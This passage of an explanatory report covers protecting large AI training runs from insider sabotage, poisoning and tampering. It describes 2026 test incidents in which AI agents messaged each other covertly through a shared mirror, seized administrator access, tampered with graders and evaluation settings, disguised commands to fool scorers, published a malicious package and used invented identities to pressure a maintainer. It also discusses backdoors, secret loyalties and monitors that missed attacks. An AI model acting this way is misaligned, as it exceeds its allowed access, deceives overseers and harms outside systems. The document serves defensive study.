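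The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, one-sixteenth of its claim, for breach of contract. It also ordered the intern, Tian Keyu, to forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

That month Tian gave his account on a podcast, and five named former colleagues published a document the same day. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports both. Tian says he stopped or froze one intern's programs about five times in ten days because the intern had been taking other people's computing time. The colleagues say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects. They allege that Tian altered stored model weights and system files that their jobs relied on, in ways that made the failures hard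 to reproduce. An award for breach of contract does not settle which account is right.

In both versions, an intern could interfere with a colleague's training job. If each job had run under its owner's account, with no one else on the team able to control it, Tian could not easily have stopped the other intern's programs. If the colleagues are right, it would have been more important to make shared files read-only and check their hashes when each job started. It would also have helped to require a second person to approve changes to those files and to log who made them. The colleagues describe almost five months of sabotage, longer than the invented cluster's whole 90-day run.

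### Mapping who can change the run

The operator starts by listing everything that affects the finished model and the accounts that can change each item. It then has to find out who can use those accounts or give themselves access to them. An employee who can't edit the training settings may still be able to edit the script that loads them. The table shows what this list might contain for the invented cluster.

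| What someone could change | Who needs to | Who else often can | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Developers | Build engineers, and agents using developers' accounts | Changes enter only after review |
| Training data | Data engineers | Anyone who can write to shared storage | The run reads a fixed copy and checks its hash |
| Settings | The few people who manage the run | Anyone who can start a job as the team | Staff store and review settings like code |
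| Checkpoints | The training program | Storage administrators and other jobs | The program can add checkpoints but not replace old ones |
| Tests and graders | The evaluation team | Developers of the model under test | The people and agents under test can't edit them |
| The access rules | The security team | Owners of the code repository | Two people from different teams approve each change |

The map should include the access rules because anyone who can change them can remove the other protections, as the October attacker did at LiteLLM.

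### Removing standing access

An operator can replace standing access, which a person keeps whether or not they are using it, with temporary access. For example, an administrator who needs to repair a storage server states the reason, a colleague approves the request, and the system grants access to that server for perhaps four hours.

If an administrator needs two such four-hour sessions a week, the account has special permissions for 8 of 168 hours, or about 5% of the time. A stolen password would therefore usually give access to very little, and a request for special permissions at an unusual hour might alert the colleague who has to approve it.

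Temporary access is much less useful against a hostile administrator, who can wait until a genuine repair requires access. It does leave a record of when that person could make changes, which narrows the search if something goes wrong.

Emergencies need a faster route than two-person approval. On the hypothetical cluster, any one engineer on duty could be allowed to pause the run, while changing it would still take two people. An unnecessary pause costs $32,000 an hour and everyone notices it, whereas an unnoticed change could waste up to $69 million.

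### Separating writing, approving and deploying

Separation of duties means dividing a task that one person could abuse into steps done by different people. For training code, one developer writes a change, another reviews and approves it, the build service makes the image, and a release engineer who had no part in writing or reviewing the change deploys the image to the cluster.

The approval has to apply to one exact version of the change, identified by its hash, and any later edit should cancel the approval. Otherwise, the author could get a harmless version approved and then add malicious code. The same procedure should cover changes to settings and data mixtures, and decisions to resume from an old checkpoint.

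Under the two-person rule, the system blocks a change until a second authorised person has approved it, which makes the rule stricter than a habit of asking colleagues for comments. The same rule is used in handling nuclear weapons. After Edward Snowden copied a large number of secret files in 2013, the director of the US National Security Agency said the agency would apply such a rule to its system administrators.

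A two-person rule works only if the system checks that two different people took part. If an engineer asks an AI agent to write a change and then approves it, one person has controlled both steps. One person can also hold two accounts, or two people may share a password so that they can approve each other's work quickly. Each reviewer should therefore have to confirm an approval with a personal hardware key.

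### Keeping logs that administrators can't edit

A log is of little use if attackers can delete the entries that incriminate them, as LiteLLM's attacker did. To prevent this, each server can immediately send its log entries to a separate system, run by a different team, that doesn't let anyone alter or remove them until a fixed period has passed. Linking the entries by hashes, as Sigstore's public log does, would expose any that were missing or altered.

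The log also has to come from a system the insider does not control. If a training program logs its own actions, someone who has altered the program can also falsify its log. The storage system, the scheduler and the network switches can each keep an independent record. If the program's log shows that it read one dataset and the storage system's record shows another, someone should investigate.

Logs can also protect innocent staff. ByteDance employees said that Tian had repeatedly blamed the sabotage on another intern, according to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). A reliable record of who changed which files could have cleared that intern quickly.

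### Vetting and supporting staff

The American Security Project notes that no US federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, because the government has not classified the centres as a separate critical infrastructure sector. By comparison, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid gave insiders the highest threat rating in its January 2026 assessment. An AI company can still check applicants' identities, employment histories and conflicts of interest where local law allows.

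Screening for hostile intent is much harder because hostile employees are so rare. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is hostile, and a test catches 80% of hostile applicants but wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. For every 1,000 applicants, the test would flag about 20 honest people and, on average, 0.8 hostile ones, so about 96% of the people flagged would be honest. A flag can therefore justify a closer look, but rejecting everyone flagged would be unfair and would leave the company with fewer good engineers.

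Vetting people when they join also misses those who change later. Tian became an intern in 2021, about three years before the alleged sabotage, so a check then would probably have found nothing relevant. ByteDance and Tian both say the trouble began with a dispute over computing resources, but they disagree about who was at fault. Tian says he complained to his team's leader without result. Publishing how a team divides its accelerators, and letting staff appeal to someone outside the team, would be easy ways to settle such disputes before anyone takes revenge. Staff under pressure from debts, threats or a foreign government also need someone they can tell without immediately ending their careers.

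Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that each employee knows only what their job requires. At the highest levels of protection, this could involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government support. The measures are designed to prevent theft, but they can make sabotage harder to notice because fewer people can read the training code. A company can reduce this conflict by letting many people read the code for the main run but only a few change it.

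### Handling departures

The operator should close a person's accounts when their job ends, or earlier if there is good reason to suspect them. It also has to replace any shared password or key they knew, transfer their scheduled jobs to someone else and stop any AI agents working under their name.

In September 2018, a former engineer at Cisco, a maker of network equipment, was still able to enter the company's cloud systems about five months after resigning. The engineer deleted 456 virtual machines, which shut down more than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers. The engineer pleaded guilty in 2020.

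A departing employee may also have left a change that has not yet taken effect. When someone leaves on bad terms, a colleague should review their recent changes to the training run, starting with those that few other people have looked at.

### Research speed, privacy and distrust

The approval rules need to cover only the main run, like the deployment gate's full policy, which should limit the delays that researchers may object to. If that run receives 20 changes a day and each takes 30 minutes to review, reviewing takes 10 hours of staff time a day. At an assumed $150 an hour, this costs $1,500 a day, or about 0.2% of the cluster's daily price.

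Waiting for a second engineer to review a change can cost more than the review itself. If a broken run needs a change at night and the second engineer takes half an hour to respond, the idle time costs $16,000. If this happened after a tenth of the invented run's 700 interruptions, the total would be about $1.1 million, or 1.6% of the run's $69 million price. The operator can reduce these delays by keeping two engineers on duty at all times and letting the system restart the approved image automatically. Some delay will remain, but that is acceptable for protecting a run this expensive.

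Privacy objections to monitoring are strongest when the company reads employees' messages or tries to predict who will become disloyal. Most of the useful evidence is about files and machines, such as who changed the learning rate and when. The company can tell staff exactly what it records, delete the records after a fixed time and require two people to approve any search of one employee's activity. Without these safeguards, the monitoring system would give a hostile investigator unusual power over colleagues.

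Some employees will feel that the rules accuse them of something. It helps if the rules apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and if managers explain that a criminal may steal an honest person's account. A company that introduces the rules just after a dispute with its staff will have trouble convincing people that the timing is a coincidence, so it is better to introduce them before anyone is under suspicion.

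### The chance of one hostile colleague, and of two

A simple calculation shows how much a second approver can help. Suppose 400 people can merge code changes into the shared version that the cluster will run, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile. This chance is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure.

If each of 400 people independently has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, the chance that all are honest is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one hostile person is about 33%. The chance of exactly one is 400 × 0.001 × 0.999³⁹⁹, or about 27%, which leaves about 6% for two or more. Without a second approver, one hostile person can insert a harmful change. If a second person must approve each change, and honest reviewers always notice harmful ones, inserting one takes two hostile people.

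| People who can merge code | Chance that each is hostile | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 6% |
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 0.08% |
| 400 | 1 in 200 | 87% | 59% |
| 40 | 1 in 200 | 18% | 1.7% |

If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, reducing the group from 400 people to 40 makes it about 80 times less likely to include two or more hostile people. Many of the 400 probably need to merge code only for their own experiments, so removing their access to the main run would have little effect on their work.

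Two hostile insiders can review each other's work every time if they can choose their own reviewers. If the system instead picks a reviewer at random from the other 399 people, it has a 1 in 399 chance (0.25%) of picking the accomplice. A harmful change would nearly always go to an honest reviewer, so each attempt carries a large risk of discovery.

An author could get around random assignment by cancelling and repeating harmless requests until the accomplice's name came up, then adding the harmful lines. The system should therefore keep the first reviewer it picks and choose a new one at random if the author edits the change. Reviewers also need to understand the code, and if only 20 people know the relevant part, the chance of drawing the accomplice rises to 1 in 19, or about 5%. The operator could then require one expert and one reviewer from the wider group.

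The calculation assumes that hostile people join the company independently. But a state that places one spy there may place two, and a single hostile employee can try to bribe or threaten a colleague into helping. In both cases, the real chance of a hostile pair is higher than 6%. Random assignment still helps, because the attacker would have to recruit many reviewers to be confident that one of them would be assigned to the malicious change.

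Stolen accounts also weaken the approval rule. At LiteLLM, two engineers' stolen tokens were enough to meet it, so nobody at the company had to be hostile. Hardware keys make this attack harder, although malware on an engineer's laptop might still alter what the engineer sees before approving a change.

The most serious weakness is probably that honest reviewers miss some harmful changes. If there is a 33% chance that at least one employee is hostile, and a reviewer misses a well-disguised harmful change 30% of the time, the chance that there is a hostile employee whose first attempt succeeds is about 10%. That is higher than the 6% chance that there are two hostile employees. Adding a second honest reviewer who made independent mistakes would reduce the 10% to about 3%. Small changes are easier to review, so an operator may gain more from limiting the size of changes than from further background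 checks.

These limits don't work if the company's leaders themselves want to tamper with the model, perhaps to give it a hidden loyalty to them. They can choose the reviewers, order staff to approve a change or abolish the review requirement. One defence is to give someone outside the management chain, such as a board member or an external auditor, one of the keys needed to change the access rules. Staff also need a safe way to report an order they believe is wrong.

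### What AI agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents show what an agent may attempt if it has too much access and a task it can't complete. They don't show how often an ordinary coding assistant would behave this way, because the tests were run without safeguards that normally protect released models.

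The largest incident took place at OpenAI. Its agents installed software through an internal mirror, a sensible precaution against malicious packages. OpenAI gave many of them the same credential, which also let them store files on the mirror. From May, agents that were supposed to work in isolation used the mirror to leave messages for one another. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-duty staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the mirror had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders withdrew the shared credential from new jobs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

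Agents found another way to exchange messages the next day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool or tamper with the program that scored them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company.

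The agents also attacked OpenAI's own software supply chain. One replaced a trusted container image in the mirror with one that agents controlled, although OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it. A job that requested the image by its hash would have rejected the replacement. On 19 July, agents using another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the mirror, then gained administrator control of a research cluster. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day.

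Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, because the model repeatedly concluded that the internet was simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done.

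The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer. According to the institute's summary, quoted by Willison, one was a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the change. The human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of its model's 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty.

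### Why agents are a different kind of insider

The insider calculation assumes that people turn hostile largely independently of one another. This is a poor assumption for agents, because thousands of them may run the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the main attack quickly joined the attack. The agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help the others. Those agents had unusual tasks, and one of the two models had been trained to be exceptionally persistent, so the 90% figure does not predict how many agents on a coding team would join an attack. But it is a strong reason not to count one agent's approval of another's work as approval by a second, independent person.

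Agents may also falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. Their reasoning suggested that the disguises were meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The operator should therefore record an agent's actions from outside the agent's machine, as it does for a human administrator.

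Reading an agent's reasoning is useful, but the reasoning can be misleading. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read models' reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack on PyPI because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which could block actions as they happened, reliably caught the behaviour. Blocking actions is also safer for a training cluster, because an explanation written after a checkpoint has been changed can't undo the change.

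### Separate identities and narrow permissions

Each agent should have its own identity, linked to one task and to the employee responsible for it. The identity should expire when the task ends. If an agent misbehaves, the operator can then see what it did and cut off its access without stopping the others. OpenAI's agents shared a credential, so their logins to the mirror did not distinguish one agent from another. After the July attack, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

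An agent should also receive only the permissions its task needs, not all of its human colleague's permissions. An agent that repairs the data loader can propose changes to that code and run them on a small test machine, but it doesn't need to approve changes, start jobs on the main cluster, edit its own tests or read the weights. It should be able to download packages from the mirror but not store anything there. That restriction would have removed the easiest way for OpenAI's agents to leave messages. LiteLLM's Agent Platform held a token that granted far more access than its agents needed.

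These limits should hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. The UK institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, and now plans to limit in advance what a misbehaving model could do. A written rule may still reduce bad behaviour, but the network has to block the connection and the storage system has to reject the change.

The harder problem is the amount of code that agents write. If each of the 400 people supervised agents that proposed ten changes a day, and each change took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, which would fill the working day of 125 people. Under that pressure, staff would start approving changes without reading them. The operator could let automated tests and other models filter changes for small experiments, while requiring two people to read every change that enters the main run. If the reviewers can't keep up, the operator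 should let agents propose fewer changes to the main run.

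## Detecting a tampered training run and recovering from it

Reviewers will miss some harmful changes, and an attacker who works through a supplier may never need their approval. The operator therefore also has to look for signs of tampering in the run itself. These signs are hard to recognize because large runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, and sabotage can look like another hardware fault.

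### Why sabotage can pass for bad luck

Silent data corruption is especially hard to tell from sabotage, because a wrong result that raises no error can spread into the weights. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models is an early record of such faults. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes 419 interruptions in 54 days of that training run, and Meta blamed silent corruption for six of them, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected such corruption to affect its training every week or two.

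*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. The run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values.

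*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at ByteDance that checks calculations while training continues. In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The GPU vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, identified only two of eight machines that the team knew to be faulty.

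Google instead repeats any training step whose measurements look suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 0.25% of steps were repeated and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. The table applies all these rates to the invented run, which uses 34.6 million GPU-hours.

| Where engineers measured it | What they recorded | Same rate on the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 419 interruptions in 54 days, 6 from silent corruption | About 700 interruptions, 10 from silent corruption |
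| Meta, later run on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 5.5% from numerical errors or silent corruption | About 410 interruptions, 23 from these causes |
| ByteDance | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0.25% of steps repeated, 6% of repeats showing corruption | 250 repeats, 15 showing corruption |

These teams used different hardware and counted different things, but their results are close enough to be useful. The hypothetical run would probably have between 10 and 25 silent corruptions even without a saboteur, so a few more from sabotage would not stand out.

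Engineers also tend to look for the wrong cause. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, found that developers normally suspected a software bug first and could spend weeks looking for it. In one case, they ran training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, spiked at a different step in each of at least six runs and stayed normal in others. The cause was a defective GPU, but malicious code that acted at random could produce the same pattern.

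Honest mistakes in code can be just as hard to recognise. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that the company Gensyn trained with its own mathematical library. A flaw in the library set some gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) to zero. The only symptom the paper describes is that the other gradients slowly grew, starting after about 25,000 steps.

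The loss can also mislead an engineer about how serious a fault is. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into different parts of two small models during training. Errors in the calculations that decide which words the model attends to barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Errors in several other parts caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. The models had only about 130 million weights, so the pattern may differ in larger models, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on the loss alone.

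A hardware fault normally stays with one machine. Every incident that Lei and colleagues' system detected recurred on the same GPU. If an error follows the work to another server, engineers should suspect the software. A saboteur could write code that acts only on certain servers, so engineers should not conclude that a chip is faulty until they have reproduced the error on it with freshly built software.

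### Comparing the run with the approved version

The easiest check is to compare what the cluster is running with what staff approved. The scheduler does this when a job starts, but the software or settings could be changed later in a 90-day run. A separate system can hash the program's files on every server once an hour and compare the current settings with the approved ones. Tan and colleagues recommend recording details that are easy to forget, such as the random seeds, the driver version and the rules for sampling data. Staff should investigate even if only one server out of 2,000 differs from the rest.

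Fast16 altered programs in memory, which hashing files would miss. A tampered program could also report the approved learning rate while using another. An independent program can partly check the learning rate by measuring how much the weights changed between two checkpoints and comparing that with changes earlier in the run.

The operator also needs a record of which data went into each step, in what order. Ordinary data loaders often change the order when the number of servers changes, which makes a step hard to repeat later. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by calculating one fixed order from a random seed and a list of the data files, so the order is the same on a cluster as on a single computer. With a fixed order, the operator can calculate the hash of every batch in advance. Adding, removing or replacing a document will then change the hash, and a planned change to the data will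 need a newly approved list.

The operator should link the checkpoints' records by hash, like its log entries, and give copies to another team.

Linked hashes can also show where two versions of a run diverged. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which an auditor repeats the training and compares hashes with the company that did it first. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 2,160 hourly checkpoints, 12 comparisons would find the hour in which the two runs first differed. But repeating the whole hypothetical run would cost another $69 million, so this method suits disputes over small models better.

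### Why honest machines disagree

Repeating part of a run to check for tampering takes much less computation than repeating all of it, but it works only if two machines that haven't been tampered with produce the same result. Often they don't, because computers round the result of almost every calculation, and the rounding errors can differ between machines.

Training does not normally repeat exactly, because the order in which numbers are added can change the rounded result. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on its design and sometimes on timing. This is called numerical nondeterminism. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, it rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

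Requiring results to match exactly is much safer than accepting nearly equal ones, because a saboteur can hide tampering within the allowed difference. Srivastava and colleagues point out that other researchers forged records for an earlier scheme that allowed small differences.

GPUs of the same model can be made to produce identical results with little slowdown. Zheng and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the calculation methods and the order in which GPUs combine their results. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut the time engineers spent debugging by 70%. Salpekar and colleagues run the same short training job on many servers and look for any that produce a different checkpoint. These methods are enough for an operator that checks its own cluster with spare servers of the same type.

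Getting different kinds of chip to produce identical results is harder. Srivastava and colleagues calculate with extra digits and then round. When a value is close to the point where it could round either way, the first machine records which way it rounded and the second rounds the same way. This gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but the largest model they trained had only 117 million parameters. Donaghy and colleagues instead wrote their library so that every chip does the arithmetic in the same order. Anyone can repeat any training step of their 1.6-billion-parameter model on a home computer and get an identical result, but training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software. At that speed, the invented run would take 450 days and cost about $346 million.

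*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a cheaper method for a trainer who wants to convince outsiders. The system takes a small fingerprint of the weights after each step, adds it to a signed chain of records and reruns a random 1% of steps. It detected nearly all changes to the training data that were large enough to matter. In tests on two GPUs with models of up to two billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer. If the same slowdown held at larger scale, it would add up to 17 days and $13 million to the hypothetical run.

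The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system also relies on a scrambled checking program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and they explicitly assume the trainer can't alter it. A hostile administrator might have months to try, so an operator worried about insiders should put the checker on separate machines that another team controls.

### How many steps to repeat

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the steps in a run are corrupted and that an independent team picks steps at random to repeat. The chance that one randomly chosen step is clean is 1 − *f*. If the team repeats *k* steps, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of finding at least one corrupted step is therefore:

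1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

The table gives this chance for three levels of corruption. The last row gives the computing cost at $690 a step.

| Corrupted steps | 30 repeats | 300 repeats | 3,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Cost | $21,000 | $207,000 | $2.1 million |

Repeating 300 steps is an efficient way to detect sabotage that continues for days, but it is almost useless against a single altered step. Repeating the steps after the altered one does not help. The cluster calculates them correctly from weights that are already wrong, so a repeat from the same weights will produce the same results.

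The repeats don't have to interrupt training. Sixteen separate servers, with 128 accelerators in total, could repeat one step in about 2.7 hours and 300 steps in 34 days, if the model fits in their memory. They also need the model's exact state just before each chosen step. Hourly checkpoints are about 46 steps apart, so the servers would have to repeat 23 or 24 steps on average to check one. That would raise the cost of 300 checks to $4.9 million, but it would also detect corruption in any of the other steps repeated. Liu and Sharma reduce the work by holding each starting state briefly and keeping it only if the system selects that step.

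The formula depends on several assumptions. The team must choose the steps at random after the cluster has committed to its records, because a saboteur who knew the choice in advance could leave those steps alone. Honest machines must produce identical results, or the team will dismiss real mismatches as rounding. The machines that repeat the steps must be clean and use the approved code and data, not copies from the suspect cluster.

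Checking unusual-looking steps first can speed up an audit for some kinds of tampering and slow it down for others. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, by ranking steps by sudden changes in the loss and in the size of the weight updates. The top of the ranking included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 steps in which the trainer had skipped the update. The ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate change. When the ranking missed skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than purely random checks.

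Combining targeted and random repeats is therefore the best choice. Targeted repeats also limit the damage from ordinary faults. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that immediately recalculating a suspicious step was effective in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Lei and colleagues' system, which uses checksums and other quick tests to decide what to recalculate, slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%. That slowdown would cost the hypothetical cluster about $600,000. But the system runs inside the training software, so someone who controlled that software could switch it off.

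Another proposal is to check a small part of every training step. In most large runs, groups of servers hold copies of the same model, process different data and average their results. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) suggests adding a shadow group that repeats the work of one randomly chosen group at each step. If the hypothetical cluster had 100 groups, a shadow group would add about 1% to the cost, or $690,000.

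The shadow group would have only a 1% chance of catching an error that affected one group in one step. But if it ran a clean copy of the software while a saboteur's code changed the results of all 100 groups, it would reveal the difference in the first altered step, whichever group it was copying. It would not reveal tampering with the averaging or with the final update to the weights, so random repeats of whole steps would still be necessary.

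### Flaws that both machines share

If the original servers and the checking servers run the same container image, malicious code in that image can produce the same wrong answer on both, and the hashes will match no matter how many steps the team repeats. The formula is valid only if this cannot happen, so this is the most important assumption to test.

The checking team can build its own image from the reviewed source code on a separate build system, but both images would share any flaws in the source code and in NVIDIA's closed libraries.

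Using different chips and libraries would avoid more of these shared flaws, but they also round differently, so the team's results would no longer match exactly. Donaghy and colleagues' method produces identical results on different chips, but only because all the chips use Gensyn's proprietary library. A mistake in that library's design could still affect every chip.

Training small control models is a cheaper way to look for shared flaws. The operator trains a small model with the software from the main run, then trains an identical one on the same data with independently built software, preferably on another company's chips. The weights will not match exactly, but the two models should perform about equally well. Donaghy and colleagues made a similar comparison to measure how much their low-precision arithmetic degraded training. Their model's loss gradually diverged from that of a version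 trained with standard software, and the gap reached about 0.2 after 400 billion tokens (pieces of text). Checking a few individual steps might never have shown that the gap would grow that large.

A pair of control models that used 1% of the main run's computation would cost $690,000. The operator would also need a few untampered pairs, perhaps smaller ones, to learn how much the results vary by chance. Control models can't reveal code that acts only in jobs with thousands of accelerators, or flaws that affect only very large models. They are more useful for catching a general change in the arithmetic, and can show whether a suspicious dataset makes a model worse.

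### Behaviours hidden in the training data

Repeating a step shows whether the cluster followed its instructions. If the approved data already contains documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour, a faithful repeat will teach it the same behaviour. Deliberately adding harmful data like this is called data poisoning. ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues, explicitly excludes from its scope harmful data that the trainer has properly recorded.

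An attacker may need very little poisoned data to implant a backdoor. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough in models of up to 13 billion parameters (reported in Lamerton and Roger, 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). The number stayed nearly constant as the models grew, so a larger dataset did not dilute the effect. The main experiments tested a simple behaviour, producing nonsense in response to a trigger phrase. They do not show that 250 documents could teach a model to pursue a complicated hidden aim, or that the number stays the same for models many times larger.

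The best check depends on how the documents got in. If someone inserted 250 unapproved documents into 250 different steps of the hypothetical run, repeating 300 randomly chosen steps would have a 53% chance of finding at least one. Comparing the hash of every batch with the approved list would find all of them and take very little computation.

If the poisoned documents were already in the approved data, someone would have to recognise them by reading. Suppose 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, and an AI monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about a million documents, of which 225, or roughly 1 in 4,400, would be poisoned. The operator can narrow the search by first checking sources that outsiders can edit and data that arrived late or without a clear origin.

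A more ambitious attack would give the model a secret loyalty: it would advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling its users or developers. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes such loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. They range from a fixed trigger that produces a fixed response to a model that continually judges for itself when and how to help.

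Lamerton and Roger trained models with narrow loyalties to test whether auditors could find them. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it. Auditors who could only question the models, and did not know whom the models favoured, could not reliably tell them from normal models. Even when the auditors knew this, their standard tests succeeded at most 17% of the time.

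An AI monitor that read the training data did better and identified poisoned examples, but it became less precise as those examples made up a smaller share of the data. The lowest share that Lamerton and Roger tested was about 3%, while 250 documents in a billion would be 1 in 4 million. Their result is encouraging for the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, where people can also read more of the examples, but it provides little evidence about the huge datasets used in pre-training.

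Unlike these auditors, a developer can inspect the weights. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier experiment in which examining a model's internal workings uncovered a hidden objective that direct questions never revealed.

There is no public proof that anyone has secretly given a widely used model such a loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That shows a model can favour someone in practice, but it isn't evidence that anyone caused this by poisoning its training data.

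Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, because a disloyal model could pass its disloyalty on to its successors. It recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data, auditing finished models and preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. Forethought calls the note rough and is not very confident in it, but the data record is worth keeping anyway, since the operator also needs it to repeat training steps.

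Testing the finished model can't be the only defence. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers would find. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, so a tester without the secret key would have to forge one to trigger it. For certain simple kinds of model, they also proved that a backdoor could go undetected even by a tester who reads the weights.

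Neither proof shows that ordinary data poisoning would produce an undetectable backdoor in a large language model. The first construction adds a signature check to the model, which someone might notice by comparing the model's design with the approved one. The proofs concern inspection of the finished model, so the trainer might still be caught during training. Srivastava and colleagues cite the work as one reason to verify the training process.

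### The order of recovery

Suppose that on day 52 of the invented run, a repeated step doesn't match the original and engineers find unapproved code on the cluster. They could destroy evidence of how the attacker got in and what else the attacker changed if they delete the code, restart the servers and carry on, as they may first be inclined to do.

The operator should first pause the run and preserve the evidence. Staff should copy the memory of some affected servers, the running image, the settings, the logs and the checkpoints to storage that the suspect accounts cannot reach, and stop any automatic deletion of old checkpoints. Restarting can hide even a hardware fault, as with a GPU described by Lei and colleagues that passed every test right after a reboot and failed again a month later. Three hours of copying would cost $96,000 in idle time, which is little compared with the cost of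 restarting from the wrong checkpoint.

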